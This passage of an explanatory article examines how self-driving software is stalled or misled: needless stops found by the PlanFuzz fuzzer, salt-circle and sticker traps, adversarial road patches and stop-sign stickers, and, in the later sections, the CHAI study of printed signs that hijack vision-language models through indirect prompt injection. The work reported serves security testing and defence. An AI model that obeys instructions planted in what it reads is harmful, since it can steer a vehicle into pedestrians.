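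Some researchers call such behaviour "griefing", a word that video-game players use for spoiling other people's games. The term covers both slashing a tyre, which works on any car, and taking a robotaxi's turn at a stop sign, which works because the robotaxi gives way. Only the second kind of act is evidence for crosswalk chicken, and the reports don't show how often it happens or whether human drivers suffer less of it. The cone protests in San Francisco and the attacks in Denver fall in between, because they relied on the car's caution but the people involved wanted to obstruct the car rather than cross the road.

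Harassment is more serious when someone is inside the car. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers in Car Is a Reminder* describes how a passenger named Fulop called both 911 and Waymo's support line while people harassed him in a stopped car. A human driver might have edged forward until the people moved. The article points out that any such remedy would require the car to behave in potentially dangerous ways. It also questions whether the legal standards for self-defence that a human driver could invoke can reasonably apply to a machine.

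Cautious cars also cause trouble for people who want to cooperate with them. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied this in "The Halting Problem" (2023), using 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos filmed by enthusiasts testing self-driving cars. University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of their examples. A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no marked crossing. The car slows down, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family finally starts to cross, the car moves off too, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat lowers the window and apologises for the car.

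The family chose to wait rather than exploit the car, and the car waited too. This is the top left cell of the table, where both sides lose time. Then both started to move at once and nearly ended up in the bottom right cell, where they collide. A driver who understood the wave would have driven on within a second or two. This looks like shallow understanding, since the car responded to people near the road but not to their signal. It also differs from the car Millard-Ball describes, which yields so reliably that pedestrians can count on it.

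In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), Brown argues that road users negotiate through movement, and that drivers can combine elements of movement to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. A car that stops completely also sends such a signal, whether or not its designers meant it to. The adults in the family seem to have eventually taken the car's long stop as an offer to let them cross.

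In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown described filming cars at four-way stops in the United States, where drivers are supposed to go in the order they arrived. The self-driving cars took a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they started at the same moment as another car, and the hesitation and confusion began again. Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who works on the same project, rode in self-driving shuttle buses over a long period and filmed them. She found that sudden stops frustrated people around the buses, even when stopping was the safest choice from a technical point of view. In her view, human interaction has no "time-out mode", so a vehicle that stops to show uncertainty can create a new problem.

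Both studies examine selected moments in detail, so they can help explain how encounters go wrong, but not reliably how often. People who post videos of self-driving cars probably favour eventful rides. Stockholm University's account also gives no rates and does not name the companies whose cars Brown filmed, so readers can't tell from it whether the current Waymo fleet hesitates less than the cars of 2023 did.

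### Testing a planner with harmless objects

Brown and Pelikan could see the cars stop but not why the software stopped them. Ziwen Wan, the researcher whom NPR consulted about the San Francisco cones, had already studied that question in driving software whose code is public. He and his colleagues looked for ways to make a car stop or give up a manoeuvre by placing ordinary objects that don't actually obstruct it. They call this semantic denial of service, a term borrowed from computer security, where a denial-of-service attack makes a website unavailable, typically by flooding it with requests.

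Their tool, PlanFuzz, adapts fuzzing, a common way to test software in which one program feeds another many varied inputs and watches for a failure. Usually the failure is easy to detect because the software crashes. A planner that stops the car for no good reason is still running normally, so the team first had to define what counts as a needless stop.

They did this with rules that they call planning invariants. Each rule names a driving situation, sets limits on the objects around the car, and states what the planner should do as long as those limits hold. The team based the rules on ordinary driving norms. For a car following its lane, the limits are roughly these:

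- Every stationary object lies completely outside the lane.
- Every other vehicle is following behind or staying in a different lane.
- Every pedestrian is off the road and not heading towards it.

If all three limits hold, the planner should keep driving. The limits are geometric, so a computer can check them. For a stationary object, PlanFuzz measures the sideways distance from the centre of the lane to each of the object's corners. If every distance is greater than half the lane's width, the object is outside the lane.

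To get scenes for PlanFuzz to test, the team recorded 40 simulated drives covering eight situations, such as changing lanes, crossing at a stop sign and parking. These gave 28,789 planning decisions to start from. The tool adds objects of varying type, size and position to each scene. If an object breaks the limits, the tool moves it to a place where it doesn't, so the planner only receives scenes in which it should carry on. The planner also receives the true size and position of every added object, so a mistake in recognising an object cannot cause a stop.

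Most such scenes have no effect, so PlanFuzz has to search for the ones that do. This type of planner makes decisions by comparing numbers, such as the width of the free space and the width of the car. PlanFuzz measures how close each comparison came to changing the decision. It keeps the scenes that came closest, alters and recombines them to make a new generation, and tests the results. The researchers marked the places in the code where the planner decides to stop or give up. If the planner reaches one of these places while the limits still hold, PlanFuzz reports a flaw. Otherwise it ends the search after 100 generations without improvement.

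With guidance, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, compared with 208 seconds when it chose scenes at random within the same limits. A general-purpose fuzzing tool that lacked both the limits and the guidance found none of the flaws in 24 hours.

### Nine flaws and their causes

Wan and colleagues tested two versions of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and one version of Autoware, another open-source system. They found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware, and checked each one by hand. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, and the ninth caused an emergency stop.

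Apollo's planner adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres to the side of every stationary object and then checks whether the remaining space is wide enough for the car, whose width it sets at 2.11 metres. If a narrow city lane of 2.7 metres has an object just outside it on each side, the two margins leave only 1.9 metres, so the planner treats the lane as blocked. If the road has no other lane, the car stops and never moves again, although the lane is empty and the car would fit with about 30 centimetres to spare on each side. A human driver would probably slow down and go through.

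Autoware had the same type of flaw, with a larger margin of 1.2 metres. In a simulation, the car was still stopped in front of the objects after about half an hour, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would have stayed there permanently. They also collected data with a real car in a car park, using a 3.5-metre-wide lane, a cardboard box and a rubbish bin. For safety, a person drove while Autoware processed the sensor data. The software detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame of the recording.

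Other flaws came from the way Apollo judged what others were about to do. At a four-way stop, the planner listed the vehicles and bicycles that had arrived earlier and waited for them to go first. It counted bicycles up to 5 metres from the centre of a lane, so it could end up waiting for parked bicycles to cross. Before using the opposite lane to overtake a stopped vehicle, Apollo checked whether anything stood in front of that vehicle, because it might be waiting in a queue of traffic. If the vehicle was a parked delivery van with a box in front of it, the car would wait behind the van as if it were in a queue.

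The researchers attributed three of the nine flaws to safety margins that were too large, five to overly cautious judgements about intentions, and one to what was probably a programming mistake. Apollo's treatment of the bicycles fits the description of shallow understanding quite well, since the software reacted to their position and ignored that nobody was riding them. The margins are closer to designed caution, because the planner had the correct facts about the boxes but its designers had chosen a fixed margin that was too strict for a narrow lane.

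The team confirmed that the flaws in Apollo 5.0 were still in version 6.0, then the latest. Neither the team's discussion of possible fixes nor Bell's account for the University of California mentions a response from the developers of either system.

These results do not show that a Waymo car has the same flaws. PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, which robotaxi companies do not publish. Apollo and Autoware also made their decisions with written rules, and in 2022 the team considered learned planners experimental. Waymo's learned planner may contain no single number like Apollo's 0.4 metres, but an overly strict limit in its validation layer could cause the same kind of stop. The researchers expected their method to work on learned planners too, if engineers could interpret those planners well enough, but did not test this.

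DriveFuzz and LawBreaker, related tools from other groups in 2022, search driving software for poor driving and violations of traffic law. None of this work replaces a test of a commercial robotaxi. The closest the paper comes is a video of a Waymo that got stuck at traffic cones that were not blocking its road. The car asked remote staff for help twice, which made matters worse, and the trip ended more than ten minutes late. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspected the planner, though they could not be certain without an official explanation.

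### Needless stops and missed hazards

Engineers could fix the flaw with the boxes by shrinking the safety margin, but the car would then pass closer to objects that might move or whose positions its sensors had measured slightly wrong. Wan and colleagues warn that developers may already have tuned these margins for safety. Bell reports that Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, attributes the industry's caution to the fatal collisions involving Uber and Tesla vehicles and the damage they did to both companies.

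Even a car whose designers weighed the harms correctly will often stop needlessly. Suppose, as before, that a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The car should then stop whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 in 10,000. If its estimates are accurate, 9,999 out of every 10,000 stops it makes right at that threshold will be unnecessary.

Stopping can do a lot of harm, though, especially on a freeway exit or in front of a fire station. If the harm of a stop there is rated at 100 instead of 1, the car should stop only when the chance of a collision is above 1 in 100. A planner that uses the same threshold everywhere will therefore be too cautious in some places or too bold in others.

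Better recognition can reduce both kinds of error at once. A car that could tell a parked bicycle from a waiting cyclist could pass the bicycle and still give way to the cyclist. But it would sometimes mistake a stationary cyclist for a parked bicycle, so its designers would still have to decide how sure it must be before it goes. The trade-off would remain, but in fewer cases.

Recognizing the boxes would do little to fix this flaw, because the planner already had their true positions. It had no response between driving normally and stopping for good. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the margin to the car's speed, since a slower car needs less room. The car could then creep between the boxes, much as a careful driver would. The researchers left the design for later work, because the right margin also depends on the car's size and the road's condition.

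A company can reasonably accept that its cars will get stuck at an odd arrangement of objects if it occurs by chance once in a million miles. But someone who discovers the arrangement can deliberately recreate it every night, and can choose a street where a stopped car does the most harm. The researchers propose teaching cars to detect such arrangements, but according to Chen, vehicles cannot tell whether someone left the objects there on purpose. Even if they could, a car would still have to stop for a real obstacle in its lane.

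Better recognition makes crosswalk chicken worse, because a car that detects people more reliably is less likely to hit them, which gives them more reason to step out. Millard-Ball therefore looked for remedies outside the car. Cities could keep traffic moving by removing crossings, fencing the pavement and enforcing jaywalking rules more strictly. Or they could accept that pedestrians will have the advantage, create more pedestrian streets, and have the cars drop passengers at the edge of busy commercial districts.

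## Traps made of painted lines

Unlike the boxes that stopped Apollo's planner, a painted line can't damage a car. It can trap one only if the software treats crossing the line as forbidden, so someone with white powder might be able to trap a robotaxi programmed this way in an empty car park. The best-known picture of such a trap is a work of art that shows a car that was not driving itself, but researchers have misled real driver-assistance software with marks on the road.

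### The salt circle

The writer and artist James Bridle made *Autonomous Trap 001* in 2017 in a car park near Mount Parnassus in Greece. It shows a car surrounded by two rings of salt, a solid one inside a dashed one. Where a solid and a dashed line run side by side on a road, a driver may usually cross from the dashed side but not the solid one. A car that applied this rule to the rings could drive in but not out. Science Gallery London describes the pattern as a "no entry" marking directed inwards.

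The salt also alludes to magic, where salt circles traditionally offer protection. Bridle had a political purpose too. He suggested in VICE's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars* that cab drivers might one day chalk lines on side streets to disrupt the self-driving Ubers that were replacing them.

The video of the work shows the car edging back and forth inside the rings. In We Make Money Not Art's *Interview with James Bridle about human deskilling and machine understanding*, the interviewer asked whether Bridle might be hiding inside the car and moving it. Bridle replied, "The car in the video is not autonomous." Bridle had also told VICE, "I don't actually have a self-driving car".

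Bridle built some driving software. The artist fitted an ordinary car with cameras and sensors, drove it around for days, and trained a neural network on the recordings to associate road conditions with speeds and steering angles. The network could follow a lane and react to other vehicles in a very limited way, but it never controlled the car.

Several retellings leave this out. The German museum ZKM's page on the work, *Autonomous Trap 001*, describes Bridle as developing a self-driving car that cannot leave the circle "without breaking its own programming". Laughing Squid's *Artist Uses Solid and Dotted Circles of Salt* describes a car that understood it could enter but not exit. The journal note *Cover's comment* also calls the vehicle self-driving.

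There is no documented case of a commercial driverless car being caught this way. Bridle told the interviewer that a machine trained to obey the rules of the road "would and should" obey the trap, but that it was an open question whether the new cars' training data included such rules.

### How a planner could get stuck

For the trap to work, the car would have to detect the salt, classify it as road paint, and apply a rule about lane lines to a ring in a car park, where there may be no lanes. It would also have to keep obeying that rule however long it was stuck, and get no outside help.

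An invented example illustrates the condition about delay. Suppose a planner scores every possible action and picks the one with the lowest score. Each second of delay adds 1 point, and crossing a solid line adds a fixed penalty. These figures do not describe any company's software.

| Planner in the illustration | What it does inside the circle |
|---|---|
| Unlimited penalty for crossing | Waits for ever |
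| Penalty of 100, counts the delay so far | Crosses after 100 seconds |
| Penalty of 100, compares only the next 8 seconds | Waits for ever |
| Penalty of 100, assumes the line is permanent | Crosses at once |

With an unlimited penalty for crossing the line, no delay is long enough to justify crossing. If the penalty is 100 and each second of delay adds 1, a planner that keeps a running total will cross after 100 seconds. This is a sensible policy for a car that can't tell how long an obstruction will last. If someone sweeps the salt away after 30 seconds, the car's total penalty is only 30. If nobody does, the total is 200, which is twice the penalty for crossing immediately. No other fixed waiting time guarantees a smaller multiple of the lowest possible penalty.

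A limited penalty for crossing the line is not enough by itself, though. If the planner plans only 8 seconds ahead, and the penalty is 8 for waiting and 100 for crossing, the car waits. When it plans again a moment later, the comparison is the same. Unless some part of the system tracks the time already lost, the car will stay there indefinitely.

Lowering the penalty would free the car sooner but cause trouble elsewhere. In a two-minute queue on a blind bend, a planner that crosses the line after 100 seconds in the car park would also cross a solid line into the path of oncoming traffic. Engineers could avoid this by adding a separate penalty for danger, so that the total penalty for crossing is large where a truck might be coming and very small in an empty car park. The planner would then behave sensibly in both places without recognising the circle as a prank, because the penalty would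 depend on the danger the line is meant to prevent.

Waymo's validation layer blocks paths that break traffic laws, so it might act like an unlimited penalty on crossing a solid line. Waymo has not published whether it treats a solid line as an absolute limit. If it does, remote staff might still guide the car out, as they can guide one onto a private driveway, or the roadside team could drive it over the salt. A successful trap would therefore probably delay the car by some minutes.

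### What maps and lidar change

Robotaxis can also use lidar and detailed maps, as well as cameras, to locate lane lines. Lidar can detect the markings because they reflect laser light slightly differently from the road around them. The map records where the lines should be, so the car can compare it with what the cameras detect. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a security study of lane-keeping software, noted that driverless taxis such as Waymo's used both, whereas cars sold to individuals with lane-keeping systems generally had neither.

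A car with a map and lidar would have good reason to doubt the salt circle in Bridle's car park. The map would show no circle there, and lidar would show that the circle had no height. Lidar might also distinguish the salt from road paint, which often contains highly reflective glass beads, though this would depend on the salt and the sensor.

However, the car could not ignore every line missing from its map. Road crews move lanes and paint temporary lines, and a car that trusted an old map over new paint could drive into oncoming traffic. Sato and colleagues add that the map and the cameras will sometimes disagree even when nobody has tampered with the road, because the car has misjudged its own position or misdetected a genuine line. The car therefore can't decide from a mismatch alone whether to follow the new line.

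Maps can also lead a car to follow lane lines that drivers have good reason to ignore. Snow often hides lane markings, and Ford's solution, according to Fortune (2016), was to scan roads in advance so that the car would know where the lines were. But human drivers who can't see the lines generally make their own paths. If everyone is following ruts that run across two lanes, a car that keeps to its mapped lane may be in the wrong place. The engineer Ryan Eustice told Fortune that teaching cars to follow those paths was "really hard". Danny Shapiro of the chipmaker Nvidia was more hopeful, predicting in Claims Journal's *Robot Cars Succumb to Snow Blindness as Driving Lanes Disappear* (2016) that cars trained on enough driving experience would learn to follow the ruts.

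### Stickers that passed for a lane

The published attacks on real lane-keeping software target driver-assistance systems, which steer the car but require a person to watch the road. Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Drive MN Final Report* (2023) found that common systems on the state's roads relied significantly on existing infrastructure, above all lane markings. A Tesla engineer named Phatak said in a deposition quoted by the AI Incident Database that "as long as there are painted lane lines, the system will follow them."

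In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, first tried to make Autopilot miss a real lane line. They used a Model S 75 with software version 2018.6.1. Heavy digital noise on the camera image erased the line from the software's output, but weaker noise had little effect. On a real road, patches around the left line made it disappear from the car's display, but the researchers thought a driver would notice even the smallest patches that worked. They judged Autopilot's lane recognition robust and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines.

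The researchers then tested whether software that was good at recognising damaged lines would also accept marks that were not lines. When they added three tiny squares to a camera image, the software detected a lane with high confidence. They then stuck small stickers on the ground at an intersection. In Autosteer mode, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right and followed them towards the lane for oncoming traffic.

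The report gives no number of trials or success rate for the intersection test, so it shows that the trick could work but not how reliably. The researchers blamed the car's reliance on only camera-based lane recognition. They thought the car should have recognised that the false lane led into oncoming traffic and not followed it.

Tesla called the attack unrealistic, MIT Technology Review reported, but Elon Musk commended the lab's work, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* (2019). Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* thought the test raised safety concerns but fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. An attentive driver could have steered back, which supports Tesla's position for a car with someone at the wheel, but not for a driverless robotaxi.

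### Dirt that bends a lane

Sato and colleagues wanted to know whether an attack could work on a road with proper lane lines before the driver could react. They targeted OpenPilot, an open-source lane-centring system that owners can add to ordinary cars, with a printed patch that looks like a dirty road repair. They kept any original lane lines on the patch unchanged and made the dirt darker than those lines, so a person would still see the correct lane.

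A single misleading camera image has little effect because the car limits how quickly the steering can turn. At 45 miles per hour, one image can shift the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next arrives. The dirt therefore has to keep misleading the car as it drifts and its view of the patch changes. The researchers modelled the car's movement, predicted what the camera would record at each step, and adjusted the pattern until the detected lane lines bent to one side.

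The researchers tested the patch in 80 scenarios built from recordings of real drives. They counted a test as successful if the patch pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time. The least noticeable version succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios, taking 0.903 seconds on average, and a slightly more visible version succeeded in all of them.

Straight white lines drawn across the same area did much worse, even though the researchers tried many positions and angles and kept the best result for each scenario. The table shows how often each method succeeded.

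| Length of the marked area | Dirt pattern | Straight white line |
|---|---|---|
| 12 metres | 66.25% | 2.5% |
| 18 metres | 82.5% | 13.75% |
| 24 metres | 90.75% | 31.25% |
| 36 metres | 100% | 53.75% |

A short false line therefore had almost no effect where real lines were visible. Keen Lab's stickers covered less than 5 metres, but the researchers placed them in an intersection without lane lines. Bridle's car park may also have had no real lane for the software to follow.

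The team also tested whether the error would cause a crash. On a rarely used dead-end road, they drove a Toyota Camry with OpenPilot past cardboard boxes placed just outside its lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. Its automatic emergency brakes never engaged. For these runs, the team fed the false lane positions directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. They had checked separately, with a camera and a printed road at one-twelfth scale, that a physical patch could produce similar errors. They never tested a full-size patch against a moving car, and they didn't test any other company's system.

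Later research has not settled how current cars would respond. In course slides from the Korean university KAIST, Ju (2024) describes another attack on Autopilot, in which Keen Lab and university researchers again found the software too sensitive to subtle stickers. Tesla has since switched to an end-to-end network, so those results may not apply to its newer cars. The Federal Highway Administration field-tested two cars with lane-centring systems in conditions such as night-time glare covering the lane lines, but those tests involved real lines that are hard to detect rather than false ones. No published experiment is known to have tried false lines on a robotaxi in service.

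### Salt before snow, and lines without a purpose

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, has discussed an accidental version of these attacks, in which a car's software mistakes lines of salt spread before a snowstorm for lane markings. Such lines are common. A passenger photographed some on Interstate 17 in Arizona and asked what they were. In the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Ask ADOT*, the state's road weather manager explains that crews apply brine before a storm to delay ice bonding to the road.

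Mitchell's source for the cars' mistake is hard to trace, and no known crash report or company statement confirms it, so the mistake is best treated as plausible but undocumented. Brine lines are white and run along the road for long distances, and longer false lines worked better in the tests by Sato and colleagues. However, those lines were angled to lead the car out of its lane, whereas brine usually runs parallel to the real markings. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 33*, Mitchell argues more generally that roads produce too many rare situations for training to cover.

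A car can also fail by correctly identifying a lane marking and following it after it no longer applies, unlike a car that mistakes brine for a marking. In 2017 a Tesla Model S, reportedly on Autopilot, crashed at a poorly marked temporary lane divider. Fortune (2017) named misleading lane markings as the likely cause. If so, the car may have detected the paint correctly but failed to register that the road layout had changed. The car reportedly had first-generation Autopilot, which was not designed to change lanes to avoid a collision, so the crash doesn't show the effect of the markings alone.

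Mistaking brine for paint looks most like an unhandled input. Engineers can add pictures of brined roads to the training data, and if that fixes the problem on other brined roads, the failure was a gap in preparation. Tesla's apparent success with broken and hidden lines suggests that such training can help. The dirt patches are better evidence of shallow understanding, at least in perception. People can see that the lane still runs straight, but the software follows a pattern in the dirt. But the researchers had to tune that pattern carefully to the software, so ordinary dirt may not have the same effect.

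Obeying a pointless line is stronger evidence of shallow understanding than mistaking other marks for a line, because better recognition would not prevent it. The car would also need to represent what the line is for, such as keeping it away from oncoming traffic. But the same behaviour could be designed caution if engineers deliberately programmed the car never to cross solid lines, or an unhandled input if the planner only lacked a way to track how long it had been delayed. In the intersection test, Autopilot both mistook stickers for a line and followed that line towards the wrong side of the road.

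Bridle's trap would also work only if the car took the rings for road markings and refused to cross them. Repainting the rings with real road paint would test only the second condition, since the car would be right to classify them as paint. If it still refused to leave an empty car park, engineers could repeat the test with a single solid line across the only exit. A car with a general rule against crossing solid lines should stop there too, whereas one confused only by the unusual ring should drive out.

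## Signs printed to mislead a car

Stickers on a stop sign can disrupt the neural network that should detect it, even though a driver still sees a stop sign with something stuck to it. Printed dirt can make a car's software see a bend in a lane in much the same way. Driving systems that include vision-language models may also be misled by the words on a sign, because these models can read.

### Stickers on stop signs

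Between 2018 and 2022, three research groups reported hiding signs from recognition software in roughly 60% to 99% of their tests. They found that a pattern designed to fool one model could also fool others. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently misled the system in one commercial car.

Most of this work used academic models, so it didn't show how cars on sale would respond. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent cars from leading brands in the United States. They list five models, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but don't disclose which four they tested, to protect the manufacturers. These cars recognise signs to display them to a human driver, and none is a robotaxi.

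The team rebuilt the three groups' attacks, designed the stickers using public models, and tried them on the cars without access to the cars' software. They drove the cars at 5 miles per hour across the roof of a parking structure, past a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Three attacks, two public models and five pairings of a car with a type of sign gave 30 combinations, and the team tested each three times.

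Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two worked every time. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised every altered speed-limit sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were used on a model they weren't designed for. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier work mostly counted individual camera images, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign.

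That difference matters because some of the cars kept signs in memory. The team showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. They removed a stop sign from the display, or showed a new speed limit, only when they passed the spot.

With such a memory, a sticker has to hide the sign every time the car could recognise it. If the car has five separate chances and the sticker works half the time, the probability that it works all five times is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%. A fake sign has to fool the car only once, so if it also works half the time, the probability that it succeeds at least once in five chances is about 97%. When the team applied this reasoning to laboratory models, one hiding attack that had worked on 56.8% of images succeeded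 in only 6.6% of approaches. The team did not try fake signs on the four cars.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the stickers fooled had it. The low speed probably helped too. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes over 20 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30, so the cars had far more chances to recognise the sign than they would have on a road.

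If a robotaxi's map records a permanent stop sign, the car has a reason to stop even when stickers hide the sign from its cameras. The map is less useful against a fake sign, because the car must obey real temporary signs that the map doesn't show, just as it must follow temporary lane lines. A convincing fake stop sign would also stop most human drivers.

### When a model reads a sign as an order

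Ordinary sign-recognition software sorts signs into predefined categories, so it can't interpret an unfamiliar sentence on a piece of cardboard. A vision-language model can read the sentence and may act on it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studies how an attacker could exploit this. The name stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI means AI that controls a physical machine.

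The developer of such a system gives the model camera images and a written prompt, such as a question about what the car should do next. The model converts both into the same kind of numerical representation, which its language component uses to write an answer. Words on a sign reach the model through the images, but nothing reliably marks who wrote them, so the model can treat a stranger's message as part of the developer's prompt. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants the instruction in material the model will read instead of typing it in.

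The team tested two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5, both now well behind the newest models. For the driving tests, the team ran them inside DriveLM, an academic system that takes six camera images, asks the model a series of questions about the scene, and ends with an action such as braking or turning. In the main example, a car is waiting at a crossing while people walk in front of it. The correct action is to brake, and the attacker wants the model to choose something else.

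Commands written by a person often failed. In two of the team's examples, the model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite the sign. In one of them, changing the sign's colours but not its wording made the attack work. The team therefore automated the search, using a second language model to build a small list of short phrases, with feedback on which ones had failed. A search program then tested combinations of phrase and colour, kept the best, and concentrated on similar ones. It searched for a single sign that would work across many images, since a real attacker can't know exactly what the camera will record.

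The team added the signs to the street images digitally. They tested printed signs only with a small robot car, with a second robot blocking its path. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's action with and without the sign.

| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New street images, digital sign | 2.08% | 81.92% | 33.08% | 51.25% |
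| Robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.28% | 87.76% | 17.40% | 54.29% |
| Robot car, printed sign beside the path | 4.28% | 92.50% | 17.40% | 42.14% |

The search program had not used the street images in the table, so the sign did not depend on one particular view. The sign has a large effect on GPT-4o in every setting. With no sign present, InternVL already chose the attacker's action a third of the time on street images, an error rate that makes it unfit to drive even without an attack. Its result on those images is much weaker because of this high starting rate and because the margins of error overlap.

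Most of the effect came from the wording. In tests where the attacker wanted the car to go ahead, GPT-4o followed plain signs with phrases from the list 66% of the time, and 84% of the time when the search also chose the colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English could also redirect the model, so bystanders might not understand a sign that works.

These rates measure the model's decisions about images, and none of the street scenes involved a moving car. The team ran a continuous simulation for a different task, in which a drone had to choose a roof for an emergency landing. Without a sign, the drone always chose the safer roof, but when a sign on the dangerous roof falsely said it was safe, the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs. The main results include no comparable driving simulation.

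### What a human driver does with the same sign

Suppose a taxi driver is waiting at a crossing, and a man on the kerb holds up a board printed with an order to go. She can read it as easily as the model can, but she knows that he has no authority over her and that obeying him would mean driving into people. Even if he wore a convincing uniform, she would wait until the crossing was clear.

Later she comes to roadworks, where a worker with a hand-lettered board directs her onto the wrong side of the road. This time she obeys, because the instruction fits what she sees. The worker is standing beside a trench, and the other side of the road is empty. A prankster with a convincing detour sign could probably send her down a side street, but she would stop trusting the sign if it led her towards a wall.

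In the robot test, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the robot ahead and a possible collision, but still cited the sign as evidence that going forward was safe. In a street scene, it justified turning across the pedestrians' path by treating the attacker's sign as a traffic signal.

This looks like shallow understanding, since the model responded to the words without accounting for who had put them there or why. It could still be an unhandled input if training the model not to rely on words on a handheld board also protected it from the same words on a T-shirt or the side of a bus.

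Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call the underlying problem "trust boundary confusion". Their three example street scenes contain the same instruction to turn right. In one the turn avoids a roadblock, in another the sign has nothing to do with the car's route, and in the last the turn leads off a cliff. A car therefore can't safely obey every sign or ignore every sign.

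They also criticise *CHAI* for asking models what a vehicle should do without first giving them a conflicting instruction from a user. When they gave seven models such conflicts, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models often read the text correctly but made little use of it in their plans. Models with better spatial perception were more sensitive to signs, but they followed harmful ones more readily than helpful ones. Most of these tests involved editing pictures or handling household objects. Driving was a smaller case study that used edited street scenes.

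### Later attacks and proposed defences

Text misleads some models more easily than others. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) notes large differences between models and examines how font size, rotation, blur and contrast affect an attack. GPT-4o's results therefore don't show how another company's model would perform on a wet street at night.

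Text can also slow a model down without giving it an order. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies words in a scene that make a robot's model reason for much longer than necessary. A car that had to wait for the model's answer would react late or stop. Waymo's faster network should be able to keep driving while the model reasons.

Another study raises doubts about how far a model's written reasoning determines its driving. Nvidia's Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they produce a path. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), the component that generates the path uses both the camera images and the model's internal record of that reasoning. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the digital text input of two Alpamayo models, without using signs. They changed capitalization, scrambled words and altered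 characters, much as a faulty speech-to-text system might.

In simulated drives, these small errors pushed the path off course in up to 72% of cases and changed the meaning of the reasoning in up to 62%. The two changes were only weakly related. The reasoning often changed without a matching change in the path, and sometimes the path changed a lot while the reasoning hardly did. A sign that corrupts a model's written answer, which is what *CHAI* measured, might therefore have a smaller or different effect on a car built like this. A correct explanation from the model wouldn't guarantee a safe path.

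Simple filtering rules prevented much of the damage in *ReasonBreak*, but filtering is harder when the text is in the street. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) proposes instructing the part of a model that processes images to ignore text, which made it better at identifying objects with misleading labels. But a car that ignored all text would miss a notice that the road ahead is closed.

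Another option is to accept instructions only from people the system can authenticate. Burbano and colleagues think this could work for a smart speaker that obeys only household members, but not on a public street, where a car may need directions from a road worker it has never seen before. They argue that the system should instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate given its surroundings and task, as the taxi driver did at the crossing.

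Chang and colleagues built a defence of this kind. It separates describing the scene from deciding what to do, and assesses the reliability of each visual instruction before the system acts on it. They report that it preserved more than 95% of helpful instructions and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%, whereas six existing defences discarded too many helpful ones. The result is promising, but a 3% failure rate would be far too high if the failures included driving into a crossing.

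### Whether the attack would work on a robotaxi

Of the designs Waymo has described, the research model *EMMA* (2024) is the most like the system in *CHAI*. It adapts Google's Gemini to turn camera images directly into driving decisions, and represents all its outputs, including the planned path, as plain text. Vanhoucke shows that the router's command, such as an instruction to turn left, also enters as text. The model would therefore receive the router's written orders through its prompt and a sign's written orders through its cameras. Nobody is known to have tested the *CHAI* attack on EMMA.

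Waymo's robotaxis pair a vision-language model with a faster network that merges the sensor readings. Understanding AI explains that the vision-language model alone might overlook objects or hallucinate ones that aren't there. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best models hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button.

Waymo fine-tunes the vision-language model on its own driving data. A further component uses the outputs of both networks to generate the car's path. In its 2026 account, Waymo gives the example of a car that has to interpret a police officer's hand signals directing traffic at a crash. A model that can do this must sometimes let a person outside the car change the car's plan, which an attacker with a sign would also want to do.

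A sign that told the car to drive through a crowded crossing would probably fail, because only one part of the system can read it. The other network should still detect the people with lidar and radar, and the validation layer should reject any path that risked hitting them.

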